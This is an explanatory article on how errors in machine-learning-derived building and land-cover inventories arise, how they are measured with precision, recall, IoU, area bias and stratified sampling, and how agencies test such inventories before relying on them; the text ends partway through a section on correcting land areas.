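# Machine-Made Inventories as Official Data: How Their Errors Reach Infrastructure Planning

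## What a machine-made inventory is and how one becomes official data

A machine-made inventory is a list or map of physical things, such as buildings, solar panels or land uses, produced wholly or partly by a machine-learning model, usually from aerial or satellite images. Planners use these inventories to estimate how many homes stand on a flood plain, how much solar power a local grid must absorb, or which villages still lack electricity. The older source for such figures is a register, which an administration compiles from its own records, such as land titles, building permits and notices that a household has connected panels to the grid. Registers depend on people filing papers, and large parts of the world have no complete one. A model can produce an inventory from images alone, and Google Research's *Open Buildings*, for example, lists 1.8 billion buildings across Africa, South and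 South-East Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean.

An inventory becomes official data when a public body publishes it as its own, names it in a rule, or routinely uses it to make decisions. This happens in rich countries as well as poor ones. In March 2025 Ordnance Survey, Britain's national mapping agency, added data on the shape, material and solar panels of over 40 million roofs to its national database, nearly all of it captured by automated methods. Such inventories are useful, but they contain errors that are seldom evenly spread. Many of these errors come from choices the makers made when turning images into data.

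### From image to list

*Continental-Scale Building Detection from High Resolution Satellite Imagery* (Sirko, Kashubin and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team at Google built the first version of Open Buildings, which covered Africa. Later inventories are made in much the same way.

The inventory starts with annotators, who drew about 1.67 million building outlines on 99,902 sample images under a policy that set what to count. In a family compound, they ignored grain stores and other small outbuildings. Where houses stood wall to wall and they couldn't tell them apart, they drew a single "dense building" block. The model learned these conventions, so the finished list leaves out many grain stores by design, and testing it against labels that follow the same policy won't reveal the omission.

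Next the model, a neural network, processes images in which each pixel covers 50 centimetres of ground, and gives every pixel a score between 0 and 1 for how much it looks like part of a building. The makers choose a cut-off score, discard the pixels below it, and join touching pixels into patches. Each patch counts as one building and takes the average score of its pixels. Neighbouring houses merge into one patch if the strip between them scores too high, so the makers trained the model on outlines one pixel smaller than the real ones and grew each patch back afterwards. In Cairo, the model tended to split large buildings into several small ones.

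Software then traces each patch and straightens its edges into a polygon, the building footprint. Because the images overlap and come from different dates, the same building appears many times. The African run produced 36 billion polygons. The team grouped the overlapping ones and kept the best in each group, judged by score and image quality. This left 516 million, or about one for every seventy original polygons.

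Some makers also delete polygons in places where buildings are unlikely. The worldwide *GlobalBuildingAtlas* (2025) takes the land that World Cover, a separate satellite product, marks as built-up, widens it with a 250-metre window, and drops any building outside it. This removes false buildings in snow, cloud and forest. It must also remove a real farmhouse if World Cover shows nothing built-up nearby, so gaps in one machine-made map pass into another.

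The output is a shape with a position, an area and a score. Open Buildings provides only these, with no building type or street address. Other makers add attributes from other sources. Ordnance Survey's *How Building data is created* lists three sources for the number of floors: the agency's own observation, energy certificates, and a machine-learning model that predicts floors from height and map data. The evidence for a building's age can be weaker. If a postal address first appears in 2008, the supplier may assume that the building dates from that year. If it has no information about the age, it infers one from neighbouring buildings. Ordnance Survey publishes a field that records the kind of source used for each age. Many inventories have no such record, which is called provenance.

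### Precision, recall and the cut-off score

In a hypothetical village with 100 buildings, the inventory has 90 entries, of which 80 are real buildings and 10 are rocks or tree crowns. It omits the other 20 buildings.

Precision is the share of entries that are real, here 80 of 90, or 89%. Recall is the share of real things that the inventory contains, here 80 of 100, or 80%. (Land-cover specialists call them user's accuracy and producer's accuracy.) F1 is their harmonic mean, a single figure from 0 to 1 that sits nearer the lower of the two:

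F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.84

None of these gives the error in the total, which is usually the number a planner wants. The list has 90 entries for 100 buildings, a shortfall of 10%, because the 10 false entries offset half of the 20 missing ones. In general, the listed count divided by the true count equals recall divided by precision. If the two figures were swapped, with precision at 80% and recall at 89%, F1 would still be 0.84, but the list would have 111 entries for every 100 buildings.

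Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. *Building Detection from Satellite Images on a Global Scale* (2017) tested its model on data in which 93% of the samples contained no building. The model did well, with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.89, but a model that never reported a building would have had an overall accuracy of 93%.

Whether a detection counts as correct also depends on a matching rule, so two precision figures are comparable only if they use the same rule. Sirko and colleagues accepted a detection if the area it shared with the hand-drawn outline was at least half of the total area the two covered. If the image is shifted two metres to one side, which is well within the shifts they report, a 10-by-10-metre house still passes with an overlap of 67%, but a 5-by-5-metre hut fails with 43%, even though the model found it. Other teams count pixels, as Liu, Qin and colleagues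 do for Houston in *Improving Building Footprint Extraction Using NAIP and 3DEP Lidar Derived Features*. One warehouse then counts as much as dozens of sheds.

Measuring either quantity takes reference data, observations trusted enough to judge the inventory against, such as field visits or careful manual mapping. Recall is harder to measure because somebody has to search the areas where the inventory shows nothing. Sirko and colleagues point out that Google's largest set of checks, about 900,000 images, can yield precision but not recall, because each image was centred on a detection.

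The makers can trade one kind of error for the other by moving the cut-off score. In the invented village it might go like this:

| Cut-off score | Entries | Real | Missed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 120 | 90 | 10 | 75% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 0.7 | 90 | 80 | 20 | 89% | 80% | 0.84 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 57 | 43 | 95% | 57% | 0.71 |

The inventory lists half as many buildings in the last row as in the first, although the village itself has not changed. The best cut-off depends on the purpose. A rescue service would rather drive to an empty field than overlook a house, so it wants the low cut-off, while a tax office that writes to owners wants the high one.

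Open Buildings publishes only detections that score 0.65 or higher, and it suggests stricter cut-offs for each tile for users who want an estimated precision of 80%, 85% or 90%. In the forum thread *Sabu Raijua building import proposal*, a volunteer for the free world map OpenStreetMap listed these cut-offs for the tile covering an Indonesian island district as 0.651, 0.714 and 0.752, respectively. A score is therefore not a probability, and the same score means different things in different tiles. Each tile covers roughly 330,000 square kilometres, nearly the size of Germany, so one cut-off applies to both cities and forest. The effect of the stricter cut-offs on recall is unknown, as Sirko and colleagues acknowledge.

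Precision and recall are averages, so they don't show where the errors are. Random errors make some villages' counts too high and others too low, and over hundreds of villages they mostly cancel. Systematic errors go in the same direction for a given kind of place or object, so adding up more entries does not cancel them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two districts have 1,000 buildings each. The model finds 950 in the first, where roofs are metal, and 650 in the second, where thatch blends into the soil. Overall recall is 80%. A planner who divides every count by 0.8 gets the correct combined total, but the first district's count is 19% too high and the second's is 19% too low. If money were allocated by these counts, the first district would get more than the second, even though they have the same number of buildings.

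The pattern is plausible. Building detection in Timbuktu suffered because roofs and sand look alike from above, and Google Research warns of the same problem wherever people build with natural materials.

### What the planner needs and what the camera records

The roofs a model detects are usually a proxy for what a planner needs to know, and getting from one to the other typically takes several steps.

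Population estimates go from roofs to buildings, from buildings to dwellings, and from dwellings to people. Google's model traces rooftops, and in satellite images taken at an angle, a tower's roof appears some way from its base. Some of the listed buildings will be schools, barns and shops. A block of flats has one footprint, while a farmstead may have five. The 2017 global study already used detected buildings as a proxy for population density and reported a clear gain over earlier estimates, but the errors at each step multiply. As an invented example, assume that 90% of 1,000 detected roofs are real buildings, 70% of those are residential, each residential building holds 1.2 dwellings, and each dwelling holds four people. The estimate is then 3,024 people. If each of the four assumptions is 10% too high, the estimate is 46% too high. The US Army Corps of Engineers' National Structure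 Inventory extends these steps to the dollar value of each building.

Legal definitions can widen the gap, as floor area shows. An aerial image shows how much ground a roof covers, while France's development tax counts the floor area of every enclosed storey, measured from the inside of the walls. A report of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, noted that using AI to update land maps made these conflicting legal definitions of area harder to ignore, and recommended that the government work on harmonising them.

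Ordnance Survey's *Where the most solar panels in Britain are located may surprise you* reports nearly 1.3 million buildings with rooftop solar panels, 1.2 million of them homes. This count records only whether a building has panels, but a grid operator needs installed capacity, the greatest power that a system is rated to produce. *Elevating analysis*, an article by Wing, one of the agency's data specialists, suggests that Britain's energy ministry can estimate the total power output of rooftop solar from this release. That requires guessing the area of panel on each roof, then the kilowatts per square metre. As a rough illustration, 20 square metres of older panels at 150 watts per square metre produce 3 kilowatts, and the same area of newer panels at 200 watts produces 4. Some panels only heat water and supply no electricity.

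For land, the step is from identifying cover to identifying use. Land cover is what is on the ground, such as grass, tarmac or trees, and land use is what the land is for. Grass may be pasture, a golf course or the edge of a runway, and a better camera will not show which it is.

### Routes to official status

Public bodies adopt machine-made inventories in several ways, and the route affects who checks the entries.

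An agency can commission a machine-made inventory. Germany's state surveying authorities and federal mapping agency commissioned a national land-cover map that a model derives from satellite images, aerial photographs and surface heights, according to the *Annual Review 2025* of EuroGeographics, the association of Europe's mapping and land-registry authorities. USA Structures, the US emergency-management agency's building inventory, came about in a similar way.

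Machine output can also enter an existing official database gradually and less visibly. The Danish state and all 98 municipalities jointly maintain a base map, GeoDanmark. A model developed and tested for it flags places where a building has probably been built, demolished or changed. The flags feed into the yearly update, and municipalities help verify them.

A third use is to audit a register. DGFiP's *L'intelligence artificielle au service de la lutte contre la fraude* reported in August 2022 that the French tax administration had used a model to compare swimming pools on aerial photographs with owners' declarations in nine départements, and that 20,356 more pools would now be subject to property tax. An official checked each suspected anomaly before anyone wrote to the owner, and more than 94% of owners agreed that their pool was taxable. This suggests that the checked list was precise,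 but it doesn't show how many undeclared pools the model missed. The new pools equalled 12.8% of taxed pools in Ardèche and 2.6% in Alpes-Maritimes, either because owners in Alpes-Maritimes had declared more of their pools or because the model missed more of them. The administration has since extended the checks to verandas and garden sheds, as The Connexion's *French tax authorities expand AI checks for undeclared property expansions* reports. The next phase goes beyond auditing, because aerial images will replace ground surveys as the source for buildings on the official land map. The Assemblée nationale's rapporteurs welcomed the technology but repeated their call for a full evaluation.

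A law can also make an inventory the measure of something. France comes close to this: a 2021 law commits it to ending the net loss of natural land to development by 2050, and the country's mapping institute produces a national land-cover and land-use map to monitor that loss.

Sometimes a machine-made inventory is the only one available. Google Research reports that the International Energy Agency has used Open Buildings to estimate how much energy communities need for cooking, lighting and machinery. Many of these places had no register of buildings that could have been used instead.

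### Finland's topographic database

National mapping agencies have quickly adopted the technique. *The Use of Geospatial Artificial Intelligence Technologies (GeoAI) within National Mapping Agencies*, a 2026 review by Didouz, Sebari and Ait El Kadi, describes projects in Britain, Finland, France, Catalonia, the United States and elsewhere. It cites a survey of 32 projects at European agencies in which saving time and money was the leading motive.

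Finland's National Land Survey reversed the usual test. *GeoAI for Topographic Data Accuracy Enhancement*, by Zhu, Raninen and Hattula, describes a 2023 project that used machine-drawn buildings as the reference data for checking the official topographic database. The database had its own faults, and operators had measured many of its outlines from film decades earlier. The model drew buildings from terrain and surface heights and from aerial photographs with 25-centimetre pixels, corrected to show every building from straight above. An algorithm then paired each machine-drawn building with the nearest official one and shifted or rotated the official outline where the two disagreed. Buildings that only the model had found were labelled "missed", and those that only the database contained were labelled "demolished".

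The team ran both checks in five areas, with 81,810 buildings in the database. The algorithm marked 1,661 buildings as missed and 11,125 as demolished. The demolished share was 8.7% in Riihimäki, in the south, and 29.7% in Ylivieska, which is mostly forest. It is unlikely that nearly a third of the buildings in a rural district had been demolished unnoticed. The agency's mapping staff found part of the reason, which is that the model can overlook small buildings among trees. The algorithm then marks those buildings as demolished. It also wrongly marked buildings as missed if they had been demolished after the flight and already removed from the database, because they still appeared in the photograph.

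The 11,125 are therefore candidates for a person to check, and the project treated them that way. Staff inspected all the machine-drawn buildings against the photographs and cross-checked the outlines that the algorithm had moved. They judged the results very useful, especially where the database was poor. Automatic deletion would have removed real buildings from the national map, mostly in forests, and left no sign that a model was the cause.

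### What changes once the data are official

Official status brings advantages. Agencies have local staff, regular flights and a duty to correct mistakes, and Ordnance Survey photographs the whole of Great Britain every three years. Official status also makes people more likely to trust the data. The head of Croatia's State Geodetic Administration told EuroGeographics that official state maps must meet the highest standards and are therefore "the only relevant ones". Most engineers reasonably work on that assumption, since no project can afford to survey the country again. The head of Denmark's climate-data agency names planning, climate adaptation, emergency preparedness and taxation among the uses of its building footprints. A wrong footprint carries through to all of these uses, and the people relying on it are unlikely to check it on site.

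A convenient inventory can soon become the standard for judging other data, even without official adoption. Liu, of the US Geological Survey, and colleagues trained a building model for Houston on Microsoft's machine-made global footprints and then scored it against the same footprints, which they call ground truth. On 15 image tiles held out from training, precision was 0.78 and recall 0.81. Some of the mismatches were Microsoft's errors, not the new model's, and the paper acknowledges this and calls for better reference data. Errors that the new model learned from Microsoft's footprints are harder to detect, because the two then agree and the score goes up.

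Warnings about quality are also easily lost when data is reused. Google Research advises anyone adding its buildings to OpenStreetMap to first remove those below the 90%-precision cut-off and have a person review the rest, but the cut-offs come in a separate file from the buildings. In the Indonesian import proposal, the volunteer who looked up the 0.752 cut-off then picked out some doubtful buildings and found that a number of the proposed additions scored below it. The volunteer could check this only because each outline still had its score attached. If a map stores only the outlines, later users can't repeat the check.

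## Testing an inventory before adopting it

Makers of inventories publish accuracy figures based on the places, dates and matching rules they chose. An agency considering an inventory needs to know how well it works on the agency's own territory for the decision at hand. A modest sample can show this if the testers choose the places well and compare like with like.

### Deciding what counts and where to look

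Testers should write down what counts as a building before they look at any images. *USA Structures*, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's building inventory, covers structures larger than 450 square feet, about 42 square metres. Counting 30-square-metre cabins as misses penalizes the inventory for following its own definition, but if testers ignore the cabins, an emergency planner who has to evacuate the people living in them won't see the gap in the recall figure. Recall is worth reporting both with and without such buildings. In *A Comparative Assessment of Global Building and Settlement Datasets*, a World Bank team (Balogun, Gevaert and colleagues, 2026) deleted every outline below 20 square metres from both the inventories and the reference data to keep small drawing errors out of the comparison, so their results don't cover anything smaller.

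The definition must also specify where a building's edge lies. In *Global Building Area Estimation Products*, Lahrichi, Allabadi and colleagues (2026) tested four worldwide products against ORBITaL-Net, a set of 1.49 million buildings that 30 analysts outlined by hand. The analysts traced every visible part of a building, including its walls if the satellite had photographed it from the side. The reference area can therefore exceed the true footprint, which would make an accurate inventory look too small.

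The test sites must also include some places where the inventory is blank. Niroshan and Carswell (2025), in *Evaluating GeoAI-Generated Data for Maintaining VGI Maps*, compared the output of two building models in Dublin with the footprints of Ordnance Survey Ireland, the national mapping agency. They used the coordinates of the models' footprints to fetch the official buildings, and found that neither model had missed any. The design probably explains much of this result, because a building that a model missed would have supplied no coordinates.

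A safer design divides the territory into grid squares, sorts the squares into groups called strata, and draws squares at random within each group. One group holds the squares where the inventory lists no buildings. Reviewers should then draw every building they can find in the chosen squares without seeing the inventory's outlines, since people tend to accept an outline that is already there.

In an invented example, a region has 10,000 squares, and the inventory lists buildings in 2,000 of them. Testers draw 100 squares from those 2,000 and 100 from the other 8,000.

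| Squares | In the region | Sampled | Real buildings found | Of these, in the inventory | Scaled up: real | Scaled up: in the inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With entries | 2,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 900 | 20,000 | 18,000 |
| Without entries | 8,000 | 100 | 25 | 0 | 2,000 | 0 |

Using only the squares with entries would give a recall of 90%. The sampled blank squares contained 25 buildings, but each of them represents 80 squares in the region, while each sampled square with entries represents 20. Scaling up the counts gives a recall of 18,000 out of 22,000 buildings, or 82%.

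That figure is less firm than it looks. Buildings cluster, and if the 25 stood in only five of the blank squares, another draw could easily have turned up ten or forty. Recall would then have come out at 87% or 78%. Sampling more blank squares narrows the range. As a rough guide, to estimate a recall of about 80% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, testers need

1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 246 real buildings

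if they pick each building independently. They need more if they pick whole squares, because neighbouring buildings resemble each other. The number applies separately to each type of place for which the agency wants its own figure. The same sample can later help to correct the inventory's total.

Reviewers also need a way to record that they cannot tell whether a square contains buildings. Some ORBITaL-Net images show mostly cloud, and the analysts could not mark any buildings in them, so a clouded village looks the same in the data as an empty field. In a local test, the squares hidden by cloud are the ones to visit on foot.

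### Matching dates and outlines

If an inventory is newer than the reference photographs used to test it, a house built in between counts as a false entry, and one demolished in between counts as a miss. Balogun and colleagues measured this effect on WSF Tracker, a map of settled land that the German Aerospace Center updates every six months. They first scored the January 2026 version. Then, wherever they knew the date of the reference images, they scored the version closest to that date. The average city's F1 rose by 0.060, and one city's rose by 0.351, although the quality of the map had not changed. Later versions tended to have higher recall but lower precision, because new neighbourhoods counted as errors.

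The year on a dataset's label can be later than its newest satellite image. The same benchmark used the 2025 layer of the Global Human Settlement Layer (GHSL), the European Commission's grid of built-up land. That layer is a projection, and the latest satellite observations behind the series date from 2018.

Once the dates agree, testers can match outlines. The half-overlap rule that Google's team applied to Open Buildings is a case of a standard measure, intersection over union, or IoU. For a reference outline R and an inventory outline C,

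IoU = area of (R ∩ C) ÷ area of (R ∪ C)

where R ∩ C is the ground that both outlines cover and R ∪ C is the ground that at least one of them covers. The result runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical outlines. Testers pair each reference building with the inventory outline that overlaps it most, allow each outline only one partner, and accept the pair if its IoU reaches a threshold, usually 0.50. Inventory outlines left without a partner are false entries, and reference buildings left without one are misses.

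A whole layer can fail this rule because it sits slightly in the wrong place. Dawid's *Geometric comparison of open Microsoft Building Footprints and official data* compares Microsoft's footprints with Poland's official register for 220 buildings on an interwar estate in Lublin. On average, the footprints were 2 metres too far east, 3 metres too far north and 27 square metres too large. The average overlap was 0.38. Displacement alone could produce a figure like that. If a 10-by-10-metre house is mapped 2 metres too far east and 3 metres too far north, its true and mapped positions share 56 of the 144 square metres they cover together, an overlap of 0.39. At a threshold of 0.50, the house counts as both a miss and a false entry, although it is on the map.

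A 4-metre shift in mapped positions is acceptable for counting homes in a wide flood plain but not for a land registry, because it moves houses over parcel boundaries. Testers can measure the average shift, move the layer back by that amount, repeat the matching, and report the shift separately.

Matching each outline to one building also leaves open how to count buildings that a model splits or merges. Niroshan and Carswell counted a row of houses as complete when a model drew it as one block, but did not count a house as complete when a model broke it into pieces. On that basis, their two models reached 88% and 79% completeness. This choice is reasonable for measuring built-up area but misleading for counting homes.

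With matched objects in hand, the testers can calculate precision and recall. They should add the area bias, which needs no matching at all:

area bias = (mapped area − true area) ÷ true area

A value of 0.10 means the inventory has 10% too much building area. The report should give all three separately for each type of place.

### Seven products in 135 places

Balogun and colleagues followed most of these steps on a large scale. They compared seven global or near-global products with reference footprints in 135 cities, communities and municipalities, many of them in poorer countries. Three list individual buildings: Overture Maps, which merges volunteer mapping with machine-made footprints; GlobalBuildingAtlas; and 3D-GloBFP, a set of footprints and heights from around 2020. The other four are grids, where each cell shows either whether the ground is built up or how much of it is. These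 are GHSL, WSF Tracker, Microsoft's TEMPO and the yearly version of Google's Open Buildings.

The team matched footprint outlines by intersection over union (IoU). They compared the grids cell by cell, counting a cell as built-up if buildings covered at least 20 square metres of it. They scored each city separately and reported the median, so that a few huge cities would not dominate.

| Product | Compared by | Precision | Recall | F1 | Area bias |
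|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overture Maps | building | 0.720 | 0.926 | 0.786 | +0.093 |
| GlobalBuildingAtlas | building | 0.533 | 0.721 | 0.564 | +0.124 |
| 3D-GloBFP | building | 0.462 | 0.449 | 0.458 | −0.045 |
| Open Buildings, yearly | 10 m cell | 0.568 | 0.878 | 0.680 | +0.123 |
| WSF Tracker | 10 m cell | 0.485 | 0.796 | 0.568 | +1.719 |
| Open Buildings, yearly | 100 m cell | 0.651 | 0.995 | 0.782 | +0.165 |
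| TEMPO | 100 m cell | 0.703 | 0.995 | 0.821 | +0.146 |
| GHSL | 100 m cell | 0.727 | 0.978 | 0.813 | +0.544 |
| WSF Tracker | 100 m cell | 0.888 | 0.974 | 0.904 | +1.845 |

Overture was clearly the best of the three at finding individual buildings. 3D-GloBFP was the worst, since more than half of its entries matched no reference building and it missed more than half of the real ones. Yet it came closest to the right total area, with a shortfall of only 4.5% in the median city, because its false entries and misses were about equally common and nearly offset each other.

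WSF Tracker, by contrast, has the highest F1 in the table but shows nearly three times the true building area. Its score of 0.904 measures how well it identifies built-up 100-metre cells, and a cell counts as built-up if just 20 of its 10,000 square metres are roofed. Because WSF Tracker maps whole settlements, including yards and streets, it is a good guide to where people have settled but a very poor one to how much they have built.

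Two quantities separate these kinds of error. For a map of N cells, let FP be the number of cells that the map wrongly marks as built-up and FN the number of built-up cells that it misses. Then

quantity disagreement = |FP − FN| ÷ N

allocation disagreement = 2 × min(FP, FN) ÷ N

Quantity disagreement and allocation disagreement add up to (FP + FN) ÷ N, the share of all cells that are wrong. Quantity disagreement is the part of the error that changes the total, while allocation disagreement comes from putting the right amount in the wrong places.

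In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 cells are truly built-up. Map A misses 40 of them and wrongly marks 40 others. Its total is exactly 100, so its quantity disagreement is zero and its allocation disagreement is 0.08. Map B finds all 100 but wrongly marks 80 more, so its total is 80% too high, its quantity disagreement is 0.08 and its allocation disagreement is zero. Both maps have 80 wrong cells, but A would be better for a finance ministry that wants a national total, and B for a rescue team that must not overlook anyone.

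In the World Bank benchmark, quantity disagreement made up between 83% and 99% of the total disagreement at 100 metres. At 10 metres, where small shifts matter more, its share was around 70%. However, quantity disagreement can miss errors in building area. At 100 metres, WSF Tracker had the smallest quantity disagreement of the four grids, 0.066, but by far the largest area bias. The formula counts cells, and WSF Tracker marks roughly the right number of cells while overstating the building area inside them, so anyone who needs building area has to check it separately.

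As a yardstick in their test, Lahrichi and colleagues included a map that assigned the sample's average building area to every cell. Its total was exactly right, but it contained no information about where the buildings were, and its absolute errors across all cells added up to about 160% of the true building area. A correct total is therefore weak evidence for a map unless the totals are also correct for each district, the level at which the agency will make its decisions.

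### When the reference is not independent

Overture's lead in the benchmark may be overstated. Part of the reference data came from the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team, whose volunteers use OpenStreetMap to map places at risk of disaster, and Overture includes OpenStreetMap buildings. In those places the testers may have compared some outlines with themselves, as Balogun and colleagues acknowledge.

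The median IoU of Overture's matched buildings was 0.965, against 0.625 for GlobalBuildingAtlas. For a 10-metre-square house, 0.965 corresponds to a shift of 18 centimetres. Two people tracing the same roof from a satellite image would probably differ by more. Overture also scored lower against SpaceNet 7, a separate set of hand-drawn buildings, even though the team accepted matches with an IoU as low as 0.25 there. Differences in location and drawing method may explain some of that gap.

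Lahrichi and colleagues found Overture's total building area about 20% too low when compared with the ORBITaL-Net outlines, whereas the World Bank team found it 9% too high in the median city. The two tests covered different places and used different releases. ORBITaL-Net's outlines also include some walls, which makes inventories look too small, while the World Bank team suspects that its reference data are incomplete in a few cities, which would make inventories look too large. An agency therefore could not safely use either figure to correct its totals.

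A model's training data and test data can also come from the same source. Liu and colleagues trained and scored their Houston model on the same Microsoft footprints. Similarly, Microsoft's team trained TEMPO on footprints from Overture and Google, then assessed it partly by its agreement with those two products.

Even an independent reference can make an inventory look less accurate than it is if the reference is incomplete. *Evaluating the Quality of Open Building Datasets for Mapping Urban Inequality* (Okyere, Lu and Brunn, 2025) compared Microsoft's footprints with OpenStreetMap in five cities. In Caracas, OpenStreetMap had 12,395 buildings and Microsoft had 179,303, of which 96.5% overlapped nothing in OpenStreetMap. Volunteers had probably mapped only a small part of the city of nearly three million people, so the remaining 3.5% should not be read as Microsoft's precision. In Nairobi,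 OpenStreetMap had 500,238 buildings and Microsoft had 325,532, and three-quarters of the OpenStreetMap buildings had no counterpart in Microsoft's data. That result is a much better reason to suspect that the inventory has gaps.

Agencies without reference data sometimes compare two inventories with each other. *Uncovering large inconsistencies between machine learning derived gridded settlement datasets*, by Sekara, Martini and colleagues, compares settlement maps from Google, Meta and Microsoft. If two maps disagree about a village, at least one is wrong, so reviewers have good reason to check the places where maps disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence that the maps are right, because their makers may have used similar images or copied from the same source.

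### What averages hide

An inventory can pass a test on average but fail in the places where a public body most needs it. Lahrichi and colleagues broke down their results by World Bank income group. The figures show area bias in per cent.

| Income group | TEMPO | GlobalBuildingAtlas | Overture | GHSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | −4 | −8 | −13 | +38 |
| Upper middle | −12 | −20 | −35 | +3 |
| Lower middle | +19 | +16 | +18 | +106 |
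| Low | −11 | −16 | −24 | +32 |

A fund that shared out money by Overture's building area would credit a lower-middle-income country with about 80% more than an upper-middle-income country with the same real building area. Some of the excess may be genuine construction, because the reference images date mostly from around 2017 and the Overture release from 2026. The test cannot separate new construction from error, which is another reason to match the dates of the images and the inventory.

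Errors vary as much by continent. GHSL overstated building area by roughly a quarter across the whole sample and by 131% in Africa. Overture's total for Africa was within half a per cent of the correct figure, but it captured differences between cells much less well there than in North America. In cells with at least 1,500 people per square kilometre, TEMPO fell short by 13%, GlobalBuildingAtlas by 14% and Overture by 25%. The study has no data for Europe.

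In the World Bank benchmark, accuracy also varied with building size and density. Among footprints of 20 to 40 square metres, between 71% and 81% of the entries in the three building lists matched nothing in the reference data. Some of these will be real huts that were missing from the reference data, or that failed the overlap rule because even a slight shift removes much of a small outline's overlap. The grid products scored highest above 300 buildings per square kilometre and lowest below 20, so their data are least reliable for scattered farmsteads.

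Okyere and colleagues found that matched footprints overlapped best in Houston, with an average IoU of 0.84 for Microsoft's data, and worst in Caracas, with 0.46. They link low scores to irregular and informal construction, though the Caracas result is their least certain because the reference data there are limited.

In *Auditing geospatial datasets for biases*, Gevaert, Buunk and van den Homberg (2024) audited four building datasets in Tanzania and the Philippines by wealth, population density, urban or rural setting, and building size. They did this because aid agencies without local data may use such datasets to estimate damage and distribute help. According to *From Bias to Accountability* (2025), a paper on auditing geographic AI under European law, they found many missed buildings and many false ones.

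Testers can guard against misleading averages only if they choose the types of place before they draw the sample. A national sample of 500 buildings might include a dozen in informal settlements, too few to support any figure for them. An agency that wants a figure for those settlements has to sample them in larger numbers than their share of the country's buildings, then weight them down to that share when it calculates the national average.

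### How Oak Ridge checked USA Structures

Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which produces USA Structures for FEMA, recently updated the inventory for nine states from Texas to Virginia. *Updates to USA Structures (Phase 3 Prototype)* (Yang, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team checked the new detections. After a new model processed 5,831 satellite images from 2017 to 2024, the team counted the newly detected structures in each 5-kilometre square and used a statistical test to find clusters of squares with unusually many. Trained reviewers then examined every new detection in those clusters.

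The reviewers examined 1,344,157 detections across 65,025 square kilometres in eight states and rejected 7,723, giving a precision of 99.43%. Precision ranged from 98.73% in Louisiana to 99.67% in South Carolina. The team left Florida out of the calculation because its review there had not been fully systematic. Typical false detections were shipping containers, railway carriages, motorway overpasses and white-capped waves.

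Reviewing hot spots made sense for cleaning up the dataset, because a small team could remove many errors quickly. But the resulting measure of precision covers only the places where the model had found the most new buildings. The reviewers rejected about one detection per 8 square kilometres, an area that held about 174 detections in the hot spots. If false detections were just as frequent per square kilometre in thinly populated areas, where 8 square kilometres might contain two real new buildings, precision there would be 67%.

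The check could not reveal missed buildings, because reviewers judged only the structures that the model had detected and nobody searched the ground between them. The choice of zones made this worse, because if the model had missed most of a new housing estate, the square containing it would have shown few new detections and would probably never have become a hot spot. A planner who reads 99.43% as the accuracy of the inventory is assuming a recall that this check did not measure.

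A separate review covered the buildings' uses, which FEMA relies on to analyse risk, assess damage and coordinate search and rescue. Members of the National Map Corps, a volunteer programme of the US Geological Survey (USGS), checked 12,328 structures from an earlier version of the inventory in St. John the Baptist Parish, Louisiana, and changed the recorded use of 3,023, or 24.5%. The most common correction, made 907 times, was from single-family house to manufactured home, while 152 structures were changed the other way. Manufactured homes are especially vulnerable to disasters, so a flood or hurricane plan based on the original entries would have underestimated the danger to several hundred households.

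The remaining 75.5% are not all confirmed. Yang and colleagues point out that an unchanged entry can mean that the reviewer agreed with it or had too little information to change it. The review form also had no code for "this is not a building", which the Oak Ridge team recommends adding. In 112 cases reviewers changed a structure from residential to unclassified but left the more detailed field alone, and the team suspects that many of these were false detections. One parish cannot represent nine states, but the result shows that a footprint can be correct while its label is wrong, so the two need separate tests. *From Bias to Accountability* gives a similar example, in which sorting walls into either brick or concrete misclassified 26% of houses because their builders had used something else.

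### Automated quality filters

Reviewing more than a million detections by hand is expensive, so several teams have tried to automate it. *GeoAI-Based Post-Segmentation Quality Validation of Building Footprints via Spatial Feature Engineering* (Chowdhury, Tuli and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for footprints that two models drew from drone images in Bangladesh. People compared each footprint with the images and labelled it acceptable or erroneous, and the team trained simple classifiers to predict the label from the footprint's shape, its neighbours and the colours inside it. They trained on three sites and tested on a fourth, which is a stricter test than holding back some buildings from the same sites.

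The test site had 4,162 footprints, of which 1,137 (27.32%) were erroneous. The best classifier, a decision tree that used only shape and surroundings, flagged 993 of the erroneous footprints (87.34%) and 51 acceptable ones, so 98.31% of the acceptable footprints were kept. Removing the flagged footprints reduced the share of errors to 4.62%. A more aggressive version flagged 91.64% of the erroneous footprints but also 631 acceptable ones.

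These results are useful for a layer in which a quarter of the entries are faulty, although all the sites lie in one division of Bangladesh. The filter works only on existing footprints, and Chowdhury and colleagues state that it does not address buildings the models missed entirely. It can also create new gaps, because the "erroneous" class includes merged houses and incomplete outlines as well as rocks or shadows misidentified as buildings. Deleting a merged outline removes real houses from the layer.

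Even a filter that removes every false entry and no real ones can make the total less accurate. In the invented village of 100 buildings, the inventory had 90 entries, of which 80 were real. Removing the 10 false ones would raise precision from 89% to 100% and leave recall at 80%, but the count would go from 10% too low to 20% too low. An agency does better to use the filter to choose which footprints its reviewers check first, and to use the time this saves to search the blank squares for missed buildings.

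## Correcting land areas counted from a map

Land maps have the same kinds of error as building lists, but the planner wants an area instead of a count. A model assigns each pixel of an image to a class, such as maize, forest or tarmac. The obvious way to get the area of maize is to count the pixels labelled maize and multiply by the ground area each one covers. The result is right only if the number of pixels wrongly labelled as maize happens to equal the number of maize pixels the model missed.

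### Why pixel counts mislead

The error in an area counted from a map depends heavily on how common the land class is. Suppose a model labels 97% of the pixels in every class correctly. If farmland covers half of a region, the model misses 3% of the farmland and wrongly adds 3% of the other half, so the errors cancel. If buildings cover 1% of the region, the model finds 97% of that area, or 0.97% of the region, but it also labels 3% of the remaining land as built-up, which adds 2.97% of the region. The map then shows 3.94% of the region as built-up, nearly four times the true share. Mapping a larger region doesn't reduce this error, because it is systematic.

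The usual correction is a stratified sample, the design that the previous section used for grid squares with and without buildings. Testers draw random points within each map class and establish what is really there, from sharper images or a visit. Then

true share = sum over map classes of (class's share of the region × share of its sampled points that are truly the target)

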